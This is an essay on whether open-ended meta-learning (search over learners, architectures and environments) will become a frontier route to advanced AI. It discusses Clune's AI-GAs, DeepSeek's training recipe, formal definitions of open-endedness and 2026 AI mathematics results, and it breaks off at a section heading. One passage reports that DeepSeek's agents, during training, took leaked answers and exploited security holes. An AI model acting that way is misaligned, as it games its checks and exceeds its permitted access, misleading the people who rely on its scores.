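# Whether open-ended meta-learning will become a frontier route to advanced AI

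## What open-ended meta-learning is, and what a frontier route would mean

Open-ended meta-learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer searches through possible learning systems, instead of people designing one by hand. The search may change how a system's parts connect (its architecture), how experience alters it (its learning rule) and which tasks it trains on. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Jürgen Schmidhuber co-wrote, traces the idea to his 1987 proposal to let evolution improve learning procedures as well as solutions. The best-known modern programme comes from the computer scientist Jeff Clune, whose *AI-GAs* (2019) proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns by itself how to produce general AI.

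Laboratories build the strongest AI models of 2026 by a different process, training one very large neural network on text, code and images and then refining it by trial and error on tasks. People make most of the design choices, with growing help from AI. Search over learners might one day replace this process, feed into it, or remain a research specialty.

### An outer loop around an inner loop

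Suppose researchers want a neural network that can learn from very few examples. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a learning rule is a formula for adjusting them after a mistake. The researchers start with ten small networks, each with a different rule. One rule makes big corrections, another makes tiny ones, and another makes big corrections early and smaller ones later. Each network, together with its architecture and rule, is called a learner. All ten learners get the same five tasks, such as telling cats from dogs or cats from horses, with eight labelled photographs of each animal. The researchers train each learner on these tasks, which is the inner loop, and score it on photographs it did not train on. In the outer loop, they compare the ten scores, replace the seven worst rules with slightly altered copies of the best three, and start again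 with fresh weights.

Only the rule passes from one round to the next, and whatever a network learned about cats disappears with its weights. If the search works, after fifty rounds a fresh network with the surviving rule will learn to tell apart a new pair of animals from eight photographs of each, and do it better than any of the original ten could. Researchers describe meta-learning as learning how to learn because the outer loop improves the learner and not only its answers. Finding one learning rule this way takes 2,500 complete trainings (ten learners, five tasks and fifty rounds). They would take under an hour at one second each, but would be impractical at a month each.

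Meta-learning differs from ordinary tuning by degree. Engineers routinely try several learning rates, which set the size of each correction, and keep the best, and nobody considers that a new route to AI. The name meta-learning fits better the more of the learner the outer loop can change.

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the two loops as two nested minimisation problems. In slightly simplified notation:

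$$\text{outer loop:}\quad \min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T_i \sim p(T)}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\left(\theta_i^{*}(\varphi),\, \varphi,\, X_i^{\text{test}}\right)\right]$$

$$\text{inner loop:}\quad \theta_i^{*}(\varphi) = \arg\min_{\theta_i}\; \mathcal{L}_i\left(\theta_i,\, \varphi,\, X_i^{\text{train}}\right)$$

The inner line describes ordinary learning. On task $T_i$, the learner adjusts its weights $\theta_i$ to minimize its error $\mathcal{L}_i$ on the training data, and how it does so depends on $\varphi$. Here $\varphi$ is whatever the outer loop may change. In the animal example it is the learning rule, and in much of the literature it is the set of starting weights. The outer line measures the error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}$ of the trained weights $\theta_i^{*}$ on data that the inner loop never saw, averages this over tasks from a distribution $p(T)$, and looks for the $\varphi$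 that minimizes the average. As the survey notes, the exact minimum $\theta_i^{*}$ is an idealization. A real inner loop stops after a handful of examples, and the outer loop evaluates the weights reached by then. Researchers also set whole tasks aside for a final test, because a rule can work only on the tasks it was trained on.

An outer loop can calculate which changes to make instead of trying random ones. MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), which Clune treats as representative of one family of methods, computes how a small change in a network's starting weights would affect the result of learning, and adjusts them accordingly. Another family uses a network with memory, trains it on many tasks, and then freezes its weights. The network must then learn each new task through changes in its internal activity alone.

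### The three pillars, and what open-endedness adds

The formula has no loop that optimizes the task distribution $p(T)$, so somebody has to supply it. Clune takes up the observation that meta-learning frees researchers from designing learning algorithms but leaves them designing environments, and he asks why environment design should not be automated too.

His programme has three pillars: meta-learning architectures, meta-learning the learning algorithms themselves, and automatically generating effective learning environments. In the formula, the first two widen $\varphi$, and the third means that researchers no longer design $p(T)$ themselves. Generating an environment includes generating the reward that defines success in it and finding the order in which a learner should meet its tasks. Clune thought this pillar was the hardest and the least studied. He also admits that the divisions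 are rough, since a network could acquire the same skill through its architecture, its learning algorithm or its environment. Researchers may still have to choose the search's "materials", such as which kinds of artificial neuron it can use.

Meta-learning by itself can stop improving. The search over animal classifiers will do so once it settles on a good rule, because its tasks never change. Clune makes the same point about self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Self-play has produced superb Go players, but no amount of Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. Open-endedness is the capacity to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. An open-ended search would keep inventing tasks as its learners master the old ones. It would usually keep an archive of earlier candidates from which it can branch again,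 since the ancestor of a later success may not have looked promising at first.

### How laboratories build a frontier model in 2026

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is a convenient case because it publishes its methods in unusual detail. By its own measurements, its September 2026 model matches the best closed models on several practical coding tests but trails them on expert scientific tasks. Companies that keep their methods private may use different ones.

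The work begins with pretraining. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, reads text cut into short pieces (tokens) and learns to predict the next piece. This produces a foundation model, a large model with broad abilities that later training can shape. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes pretraining on 45 trillion tokens, with about seven tokens of pure text for each one from material that includes images. The designers chose an architecture with 40 layers, each containing 384 specialised sub-networks, six of which work on any given token. They used one optimiser (the learning rule, in the terms used above) for most of the weights and others for the rest. They also fixed in advance the size of the corrections, which rises over the first 2,000 steps, stays constant until 28 trillion tokens, falls to a tenth of that level by 40 trillion and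 then stays there. An outer loop could in principle vary all of these choices, but the report presents them as settings.

Post-training comes next, and it is much the same across the laboratories that describe it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the subject, finds the same basic sequence in the published recipes of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, in which the model first imitates good worked examples and then practises by reinforcement learning. R1 went through this cycle twice, and the second round of imitation used the best answers from the first round of practice. The first round of imitation can be small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at a few thousand examples for R1, and explains that without it the practice stage became unstable, with answers that mixed languages or got stuck in loops.

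Reinforcement learning here means that the model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards what worked. Laboratories prefer tasks with checkable outcomes, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model well below the frontier, explains that if a program can check every answer, nobody has to train a second model as a judge, whose errors could overwhelm the training signal. But the check has to be sound. During training, DeepSeek's agents took answers that had leaked through a software download service and exploited recently disclosed security holes.

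The last stage merges specialist models into one. For its previous generation, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, then trained a single model to match all of them on answers that the single model itself produced (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). V4.1-Flash learned from more than 40 such experts.

Automation has gone furthest in creating tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes training a model to write training tasks, with rewards for tasks that are hard and free of flaws. For coding, one AI agent picks a starting point in a public software project, or in a recorded session with a real user, and designs the tests. Another sets up the task in an isolated container, several more attempt it, an inspector looks for mistakes and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes them. This is recognisably part of Clune's programme for generated environments, but it is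 not open-ended, because the tasks are built from existing human software and records of human work, and people decided what kinds of task to make.

The report attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and environments. But the team deliberately left the algorithm unchanged, so the result doesn't show what a better learning rule would have added and isn't evidence against searching for new algorithms.

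People do by hand much of what an automated outer loop would do. DeepSeek's engineers merge the results of parallel reinforcement-learning runs and restart training from the merged model. In the final stage, they may change the data mixture and the teachers while the model is training. A research group that tries variants and keeps the good ones is also an outer loop, but it is slow and can test only a few variants.

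### Four things that people confuse

The phrase "AI that improves AI" covers many processes, so people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another. The table separates four of them.

| | What varies | Who or what proposes the change | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search from scratch | The architecture, learning rule, starting weights or environment of learners with no pretraining | Random mutation, or a gradient (a calculation of which small change would help) | The score after inner-loop training |
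| Search led by a language model | Program code, either for training a model or for the scaffold around one | A pretrained model, often one that reads the results of earlier attempts | Measured results, which decide what the search keeps |
| Automated AI research | Anything a researcher might work on: questions, data, code, experiments | AI agents, usually towards goals that people set | Experimental results, and the judgement of agents or people; no population of candidates is necessary |
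| Implicit meta-learning | The weights of one model in ordinary training | The ordinary training algorithm | The ordinary training objective; nothing compares learners |

The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control code around a model whose weights stay fixed. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the control code the harness and define an agentic language model as a language model plus its harness. The distinction between scaffold and model matters when someone announces a self-improving agent, because a better scaffold can make the same model far more useful without the model learning anything. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, rewrites its own code, so it belongs in the row for search led by a language model.

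Some systems don't separate the inner and outer loops cleanly. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads a small network's internal state and changes its data, objective, update rule or architecture while the network is still training. If the company's account is right, the outer loop no longer waits for the inner loop to finish, which would avoid many of the 2,500 trainings in the animal example.

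Other kinds of self-modification are not meta-learning. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited some of its own weights without training and, in its best session, raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The model's answers improved, but nobody showed that it had become better at learning.

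The same agent could carry out both search led by a language model and automated AI research, but the two differ in how ideas are selected. A search needs a reliable score and many attempts. It can succeed even if the model's proposals are mostly mediocre, as long as the score identifies the occasional good one. An automated researcher has to choose the question and judge what the result means. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence on a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet do so. This finding concerns automated research and leaves open how far a cruder search can get.

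Implicit meta-learning is the biggest problem for the case for search. A large language model often does a new task better after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Ren and colleagues hold that this in-context learning works as a form of meta-learning, because the model's store of what it has just read acts like a set of temporary weights. Hoppmann and Scholz are more cautious, writing that without precise definitions and measures it is hard to tell how far such abilities amount to genuine meta-learning. If Ren and colleagues are right, ordinary pretraining already produces models that have learned how to learn, without a search over learners. In-context learning would then be closer to a competitor to explicit search than a success its advocates could claim.

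### Where the threshold lies

Here, a method counts as a frontier route when the strongest general-purpose models owe a large share of their capability to it. The share is large if rebuilding a model without the method, using the same computation, money and number of trials on something simpler (an equal-budget baseline), would make it worse by roughly a generation. As a rough illustration of a generation, in DeepSeek's own tests V4-Flash solved 54.4% of DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks, and V4.1-Flash solved 74.2%. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks very probably qualifies, since DeepSeek's scores on coding tests were still rising as it used more computation for this training. A search that cuts the cost of training by two per cent would be useful but would not qualify.

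The test is mostly a thought experiment. Hardly anyone can afford to build a frontier model twice, so the evidence has to come from smaller experiments and from what laboratories disclose. Gains from scaffolds, the code around a model, also need to be counted separately from gains in the model itself.

The strong claim about open-ended meta-learning is that search over learners will replace today's pipeline. An outer loop would start with little or no pretraining, find the architecture, learning rule and environments, and produce a system more capable than pretrained transformers. This claim is closest to what Clune proposed in 2019. He thought his path was more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, partly because evolution had already produced general intelligence. He stressed his uncertainty, however, and expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term.

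The modest claim is that search will supply parts of the pipeline, such as a better optimiser, a form of attention that needs less compute, or a steady source of training environments. People and pretrained models would remain at the centre. DeepSeek's automatic task-making already does some of this for environments, though it mainly selects tasks, and no outer loop compares learners trained on different ones. Success with parts would not establish the strong claim, because a better optimiser for transformers, for example, makes transformers harder to replace.

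Clune expects that an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce a machine whose inner workings people do not understand. He also sees it as an advantage that small teams could start work on the method right away. If the strong claim is true, regulators who watch only a few giant laboratories may therefore miss the development that matters. If only the modest claim is true, the same laboratories will go on building the same kind of model, but faster and with fewer people in a position to notice when a search has found a loophole in how it is scored.

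## The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Clune offered open-ended search as a promising route to general AI. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, June 2024), by eight researchers at Google DeepMind, makes the stronger claim that no system could be superhuman without being open-ended. Superhuman here means able to do a wide range of tasks at a level that no person can match. If the claim is right, every laboratory trying to build such a system will eventually need open-endedness. The argument does not settle whether it will also need a search over learners.

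### Novelty and learnability

The definition considers a system $S$ that produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$ An artifact can be anything the system makes, such as an aircraft design or a strategy for the board game Go. An observer $O$ sees the artifacts in order. After the first $t$ of them, the observer has a statistical model $\hat{X}_t$ that predicts any later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error in that prediction, so a higher loss means the artifact surprised the observer more. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random outcomes, $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is".

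The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(t,T')\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(t,T)\right]$$

Imagine an observer who stops learning after $t$ artifacts. However much artifact $T$ surprises this person, some later artifact $T'$ will surprise them more.

The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(t',T)\right] < \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(t,T)\right]$$

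Here the artifact $T$ stays the same while the observer's experience grows from $t$ artifacts to $t'$. More experience must always improve the observer's prediction of $T$. A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions.

Television static is learnable but not novel, so it meets only one of the two conditions. Suppose each dot is equally likely to be any of four shades of grey, and the loss is the number of bits of surprise per dot. An observer who begins by expecting mostly black dots has a loss above two bits. Static is learnable because the loss falls as the observer learns that the shades are equally common. It approaches two bits, the lowest possible. Static is not novel, because an observer who stops learning after ten frames finds frame 1,000,000 exactly as hard to predict as frame 1,000. Hughes and colleagues write that the novelty disappears once the observer's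 model has converged, but by their formula there was never any, since every frame comes from the same distribution.

If someone switches the television at intervals to a channel with its own random pattern, each new channel can surprise the observer, but the old channels give no clue to the next one. A longer history doesn't improve the observer's predictions, so the system isn't learnable.

### One system, several verdicts

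A much duller machine passes both tests. It keeps a number, starts at zero, and adds or subtracts one according to the toss of a coin. The observer's best guess at any later value is the current value, and the average squared error of that guess equals the number of tosses in between:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(t,T)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(X_T - X_t)^2\right] = T - t$$

The error grows as $T$ moves further away, so the machine is novel, and shrinks as $t$ approaches $T$, so it is learnable. The coin-tossing machine is therefore open-ended forever, although it is not intelligent. This result depends on the choice of loss. An observer who cares only whether the number is odd or even can always predict this correctly, because odd and even alternate, so for that observer the machine is neither novel nor learnable.

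Hughes and colleagues intend this dependence. They treat the interesting parts of an artifact as whatever the observer decides is worth learning about, and the observer expresses that choice through the loss. The observer must fix the loss without knowing the system, because otherwise they could discard the system's artifacts and judge ones they made themselves. Hughes and colleagues would presumably answer the coin example by saying that nobody wants to predict such a number, but people pay for forecasts of share prices, which behave somewhat like one. Either way, the definition alone does not pick out intelligent systems. That depends on choosing a human observer with human interests, and the paper does treat people as the observers who matter most.

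Whether a system counts as open-ended depends as much on what the observer already knows as on the loss. The paper's main example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which kept finding strategies that beat human experts even after the experts had studied its earlier games. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in its successor, AlphaZero. An average player would be surprised early on but would stop learning once the moves became too strange to imitate.

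Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the time horizon. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will find them open-ended until memory runs out. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is can no longer follow the article on the chain rule, so the learnability condition fails. Other systems stop being open-ended even if the observer's memory doesn't run out. The paper calls a system finitely open-ended if the conditions hold up to some time $\tau$, and it gives DeepMind's simulated agent AdA a $\tau$ of about one month of training.

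The definition also excludes some useful systems. A program that found one good medicine every month forever, each as surprising as the last to a chemist whose knowledge stopped in January, would fail the novelty condition, which requires surprise to grow. The learnability condition fails if even one artifact doesn't help predict even one later artifact. The paper acknowledges that this is strict and suggests a weaker version, in which the probability that extra experience fails to help stays below some small $\delta$.

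Earlier writers, including Stepney and Hickinbotham, had doubted that anyone could measure open-endedness objectively. Hughes and colleagues reply that the judgment is objective once the observer is specified, since an experimenter can test how well people predict the system. Later definitions don't rely on surprise. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a rigorous definition, and proposes asking whether continual improvement in performance requires a steady intake of useful information. The coin-tossing machine would probably fail that test, because watching it never improves anyone's guess at the next toss. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes a measure of whether the space of possibilities expands, and a machine with one fixed rule cannot expand it. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) looks for a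 shrinking set of reusable building blocks that combine in a growing number of ways. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another, so the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended means something different under each definition.

### Three claims

To get from open-endedness to a case for search over learners, an advocate needs three claims:

- Claim A: any superhuman intelligence would be open-ended.
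- Claim B: training on a fixed dataset cannot make a system open-ended.
- Claim C: making a system open-ended takes an explicit outer loop over learners.

Hughes and colleagues argue for A and for a cautious form of B. They do not argue for C.

The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended is that people accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes them at everything must outdo them at invention too. This is almost true by the definition of "superhuman", because human scientists would still be better at something than a machine that could discover nothing new.

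The argument runs into trouble with learnability, because a superhuman system might go on making discoveries that no person can follow. The authors accept that such a system would stop being open-ended for human observers, and they regard that outcome as both unsafe and useless. So if the observers are human, superhuman ability does not guarantee open-endedness, and the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended becomes a requirement that builders ought to meet. The claim holds as a prediction only if the observer can be another machine or the system itself, which the definition allows.

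### Claim B and the fixed dataset

The argument that language models are not open-ended starts from their training. A model learns the distribution of a fixed dataset, so an observer could in principle learn it too, and would then find the model's output unsurprising. No person has absorbed the text of the internet, so on this view a model may still look open-ended to people when the subject is broad enough to exceed what a person can remember. Its limits would show when the subject narrows, and the evidence offered is the failures of language models at planning tasks.

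Their second argument is more practical. They doubt that anyone could efficiently collect, in advance, a dataset that teaches a model to make discoveries, because people seldom record how ideas develop and because a discoverer has to keep adapting to what it has already found. They don't deny that such a dataset could exist. They therefore defend a much weaker version of B, with "unlikely" in place of "cannot".

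One objection is that the dataset is not really fixed. Laboratories retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' interactions with people. Hughes and colleagues reply that if fresh experience helps, builders should add it on purpose. The reply is fair, but it weakens their argument, because it means that B holds for a single training run and may fail for a laboratory that trains a new model every few months on data from people and earlier models. Such a laboratory, taken as a whole, might already be a slow open-ended system.

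A deeper objection is that a language model's output depends on its prompt, so fixed weights do not imply a fixed stream of outputs. The coin-tossing machine's rule never changes either, yet the machine is open-ended because it keeps track of where it has got to. A language model that writes notes and reads them back also combines a fixed rule with a memory. "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" concedes that context breaks the logic of its argument. It says a model could in principle use its context to recombine ideas in an open-ended way, provided that some external measure of validity sorted the good ones from the bad. Memory would then be the limit, because a prompt has a maximum length and the notes would have to accumulate outside it.

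### The forecast of a plateau

The same paper forecast in 2024 that improvement from scaling alone, on passive data, would "soon plateau" and would not be enough to reach superhuman intelligence. Passive data means existing text, images and video, as opposed to data that a model generates by acting.

AI systems have kept improving. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, tops the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. This progress does not refute the forecast, because laboratories stopped relying on passive data alone. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the OpenAI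 researcher Alexander Wei credits general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. His colleague Jerry Tworek said that OpenAI used the same reinforcement-learning system for this result, a near-win in a programming contest and the company's new general agent.

These facts could mean that gains from passive data shrank and reinforcement learning took over as the source of progress, or that passive data kept producing gains and reinforcement learning added more. DeepSeek still pretrains on trillions of tokens, which would be an odd use of money if the gains had vanished. Settling the question would require testing a series of base models, before any reinforcement learning, to see whether each tenfold increase in computation improves them less than the one before. Few people outside the laboratories have those models. The forecast is also hard to disprove because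 "soon" sets no date.

The rising scores do rule out the cruder forecast that overall progress would stall unless laboratories built open-ended systems. Hughes and colleagues never made that forecast, and they list reinforcement learning among the ways forward.

### New mathematics from frontier models

Mathematics is a good place to test claim B, because a model cannot have copied the solution of a problem that nobody had solved. But it is easy to mistake a solved problem for an unsolved one. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, had missed.

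Claims from 2026 are better supported. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős asked in 1946. The proof was 18 pages long. It was later translated into 1.2 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Epoch AI then built a benchmark that deals with the copying problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for interest and difficulty from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt per problem, $300 of computation, 72 hours and no internet access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that the published training data of every model tested up to 29 October ends before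 anyone had solved any of the problems.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the official run, and the four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts with bigger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 each. Most of the unsolved problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts each. So the model's success depended far more on which problem it attempted than on luck. Epoch AI concluded that such breakthroughs are real but still fairly uncommon.

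Five weeks later they looked less rare. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 benchmark conjectures, and Epoch AI credits OpenAI's release with many of them.

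The manuscripts warrant more caution than the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, after a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised 14 others, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in the unchecked proofs.

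Even a Lean check covers only what the code states. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof and a paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two do not match, though Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem. In another case, the code may be correct but the claim overstated. A committee of physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objects that the official prize terms explicitly exclude such an existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory.

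The best-checked large result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude and writes that it far outpaced him near the end. It is hard to say from outside how much of the discovery belongs to the model.

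For claim B, these results show that the remark about a narrow subject exposing a model's inability to find new and correct solutions no longer holds in mathematics. They do not refute the main argument, because the models had almost certainly trained with reinforcement learning and so had not learned from passive data alone. The benchmark attempts also fit what Hughes and colleagues said about context. The agent keeps working with its weights fixed until a proof passes or the budget runs out, and Lean provides the external measure of validity.

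The results do not meet the paper's definition of open-endedness. Novelty requires surprise that keeps growing over a long sequence, and a few months of results cannot show that. People also set at least the benchmark's problems. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed part of its own list, because some of the questions were so specific or contradicted expert belief. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If they are right, the model did some of the task generation that open-endedness requires. It is also unclear how new the ideas are. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the unsolved half of the problem has no similar work to build on, and he guesses that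 a solution is pretty far off.

The record is most mixed on learnability for human observers. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills result does not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. The May disproof, by contrast, drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the question before, and within days related techniques had helped to solve other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine. Specialists learn something from a proof they can reuse, but they may learn nothing from a million lines of correct code, which would then be novel without being learnable, like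 the television that keeps changing channel.

### Claim C and the four paths

Claim C is the one that would make open-ended meta-learning a frontier route, but the paper offers little support for it. Hughes and colleagues sketch four overlapping paths from foundation models to open-ended ones, and say the list is neither prescriptive nor complete.

The first path is reinforcement learning, in which an agent shapes its own stream of experience. The paper's example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. A language model sets Voyager a series of tasks, and Voyager saves the skills that work to a library. It does not update the model's weights or compare different learners. The second path is self-improvement, in which one model criticises its own answers, generates new training examples and learns from them, producing a single line of successive versions.

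Task generation comes closer to an outer loop, since it changes what a learner trains on. The simple version adjusts task difficulty to suit one agent. A fuller version, such as the paper's example POET, evolves a population of environments and agents together. This is a search over learners in a modest sense, although the learning rule stays fixed. The fourth path, evolutionary algorithms, works like search led by a language model, but it often evolves a solution rather than a learner. FunSearch evolves programs that express new mathematical results, and these programs do not learn. Eureka evolves the reward functions used to train a simulated robot, so it does change how a learner trains.

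An outer loop over learners is therefore one option among several. AlphaGo, the paper's first example of an open-ended system, had no outer loop and improved by self-play, with an architecture and a learning rule that its designers had chosen. OpenAI's mathematics results from October 2026 are further evidence, since nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt, as The Indian Express reports from *Scientific American*.

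The argument also has a logical gap, because claims A and B concern a property the finished system must have, while C concerns the method of building it. Evolution produced humans, who invent things without running an evolutionary search over brains. A laboratory could similarly build an open-ended system through ordinary training plus practice on tasks, as long as it had a continuing supply of tasks.

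A later preprint, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), comes closer to a case for C. It presents a formal argument that no amount of optimisation within a fixed way of representing the world yields open-ended intelligence. The system must notice that it has exhausted its current representation, create a new one and continue reasoning within it. That resembles an outer loop, since something has to build the next learner. But the argument assumes an unbounded source of novelty, and the preprint notes that no finite machine can be one. Either the assumption fails for real systems or the novelty comes from outside the individual system. Other agents, human users and experiments on the physical world could all supply it without a search over learners.

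## The arguments from evolution, from the history of machine learning, and from computing cost

Even if superhuman AI has to be open-ended, building it doesn't necessarily require searching over learners, so the case for search needs other support. Clune makes a practical case that search might get there sooner, for four main reasons. Learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. Darwinian evolution has already produced general intelligence. An outer loop can use as much computation as anyone supplies. And the alternative, which he calls the manual path, ends with the daunting job of combining dozens or hundreds of hand-made parts into one machine.

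Seven years later, hand-built systems are still ahead, as he expected they would be for a while. He compared this period to the years before 2012, when hand-built vision systems beat learned ones.

### Hand-made parts and learned parts

Clune's clearest example is computer vision. Programmers first tried to write rules for seeing, which worked badly. They then designed detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computation to let a network learn the detectors too, and performance improved. Clune finds the same sequence in speech, translation and touch, and expects the design of learning systems to follow it.

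That last step goes beyond the history he cites. In vision, systems began to learn what to look for in an image instead of relying on people to specify it, but people still designed the learner, including the network's layout and the rule for adjusting its weights. So the history mostly shows hand-designed learners beating hand-designed knowledge. The claim that learners found by search beat hand-designed ones needs separate evidence, and in 2019 Clune's main evidence for it was a few architecture searches that had led image-recognition benchmarks.

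The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton drew a broader lesson from 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that general methods that exploit computation win in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, massive search surpassed methods built on human understanding in 1997, and the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In Sutton's account, building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off.

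Both sides can cite Sutton's essay. Sutton advises researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity, and an outer loop over learners sounds like one. But a transformer is also a general method that exploits computation. People designed it, then trained ever larger versions on more data. In *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, Cook mentions articles that treat the language models GPT-4 and Grok 3 as further cases of the lesson, and neither case needs an outer loop.

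The word "search" adds to the confusion. A chess program searches through possible moves, and none of Sutton's main examples involves a search through possible learners. His essay gives a good reason to prefer methods that improve with more computation, but it doesn't address whether additional computation would help more in an outer loop or in one bigger training run.

Clune partly anticipated this. He allowed that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, but added that a system that learned everything from a few basic principles would look more like his approach than like hand engineering. On that reading, he could count the transformer as a partial success, but his prediction would be almost impossible to disprove, since any sufficiently simple and general design would confirm it. If the claim is that outer loops will matter, the transformer counts as hand design because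 people chose its architecture, however much it learns.

### Assembling the parts

Clune lists more than 50 candidate building blocks for general AI, from standard network components to causal reasoning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think), and he says the list is very incomplete. Combining them is hard because a block that works well with some blocks fails with others, and because each block may itself be a network that nobody fully understands. The notable attempts he knew of had combined about six to thirteen blocks. He thought that combining them all might need something like the Apollo programme, whereas science mostly rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year.

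The organisational obstacle turned out to be smaller than Clune feared. Laboratories built large teams around single models, as he said they might once the building blocks were known. The technical obstacle also shrank. Large language models do not need a separate module for causal reasoning, and whatever ability they have in it comes from training. This supports Clune's instinct that it is better to learn an ability than to build it, but the models learned through ordinary training, without any comparison of learners.

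Part of the argument holds. The DeepSeek recipe still contains many interacting choices, such as the number of layers, the optimisers and the mixture of data, and people cannot easily predict how changing one will affect the others. A search can test combinations without anyone needing to understand them. This supports the modest claim that search is useful for tuning a pipeline that people have designed.

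### Evolution as an existence proof

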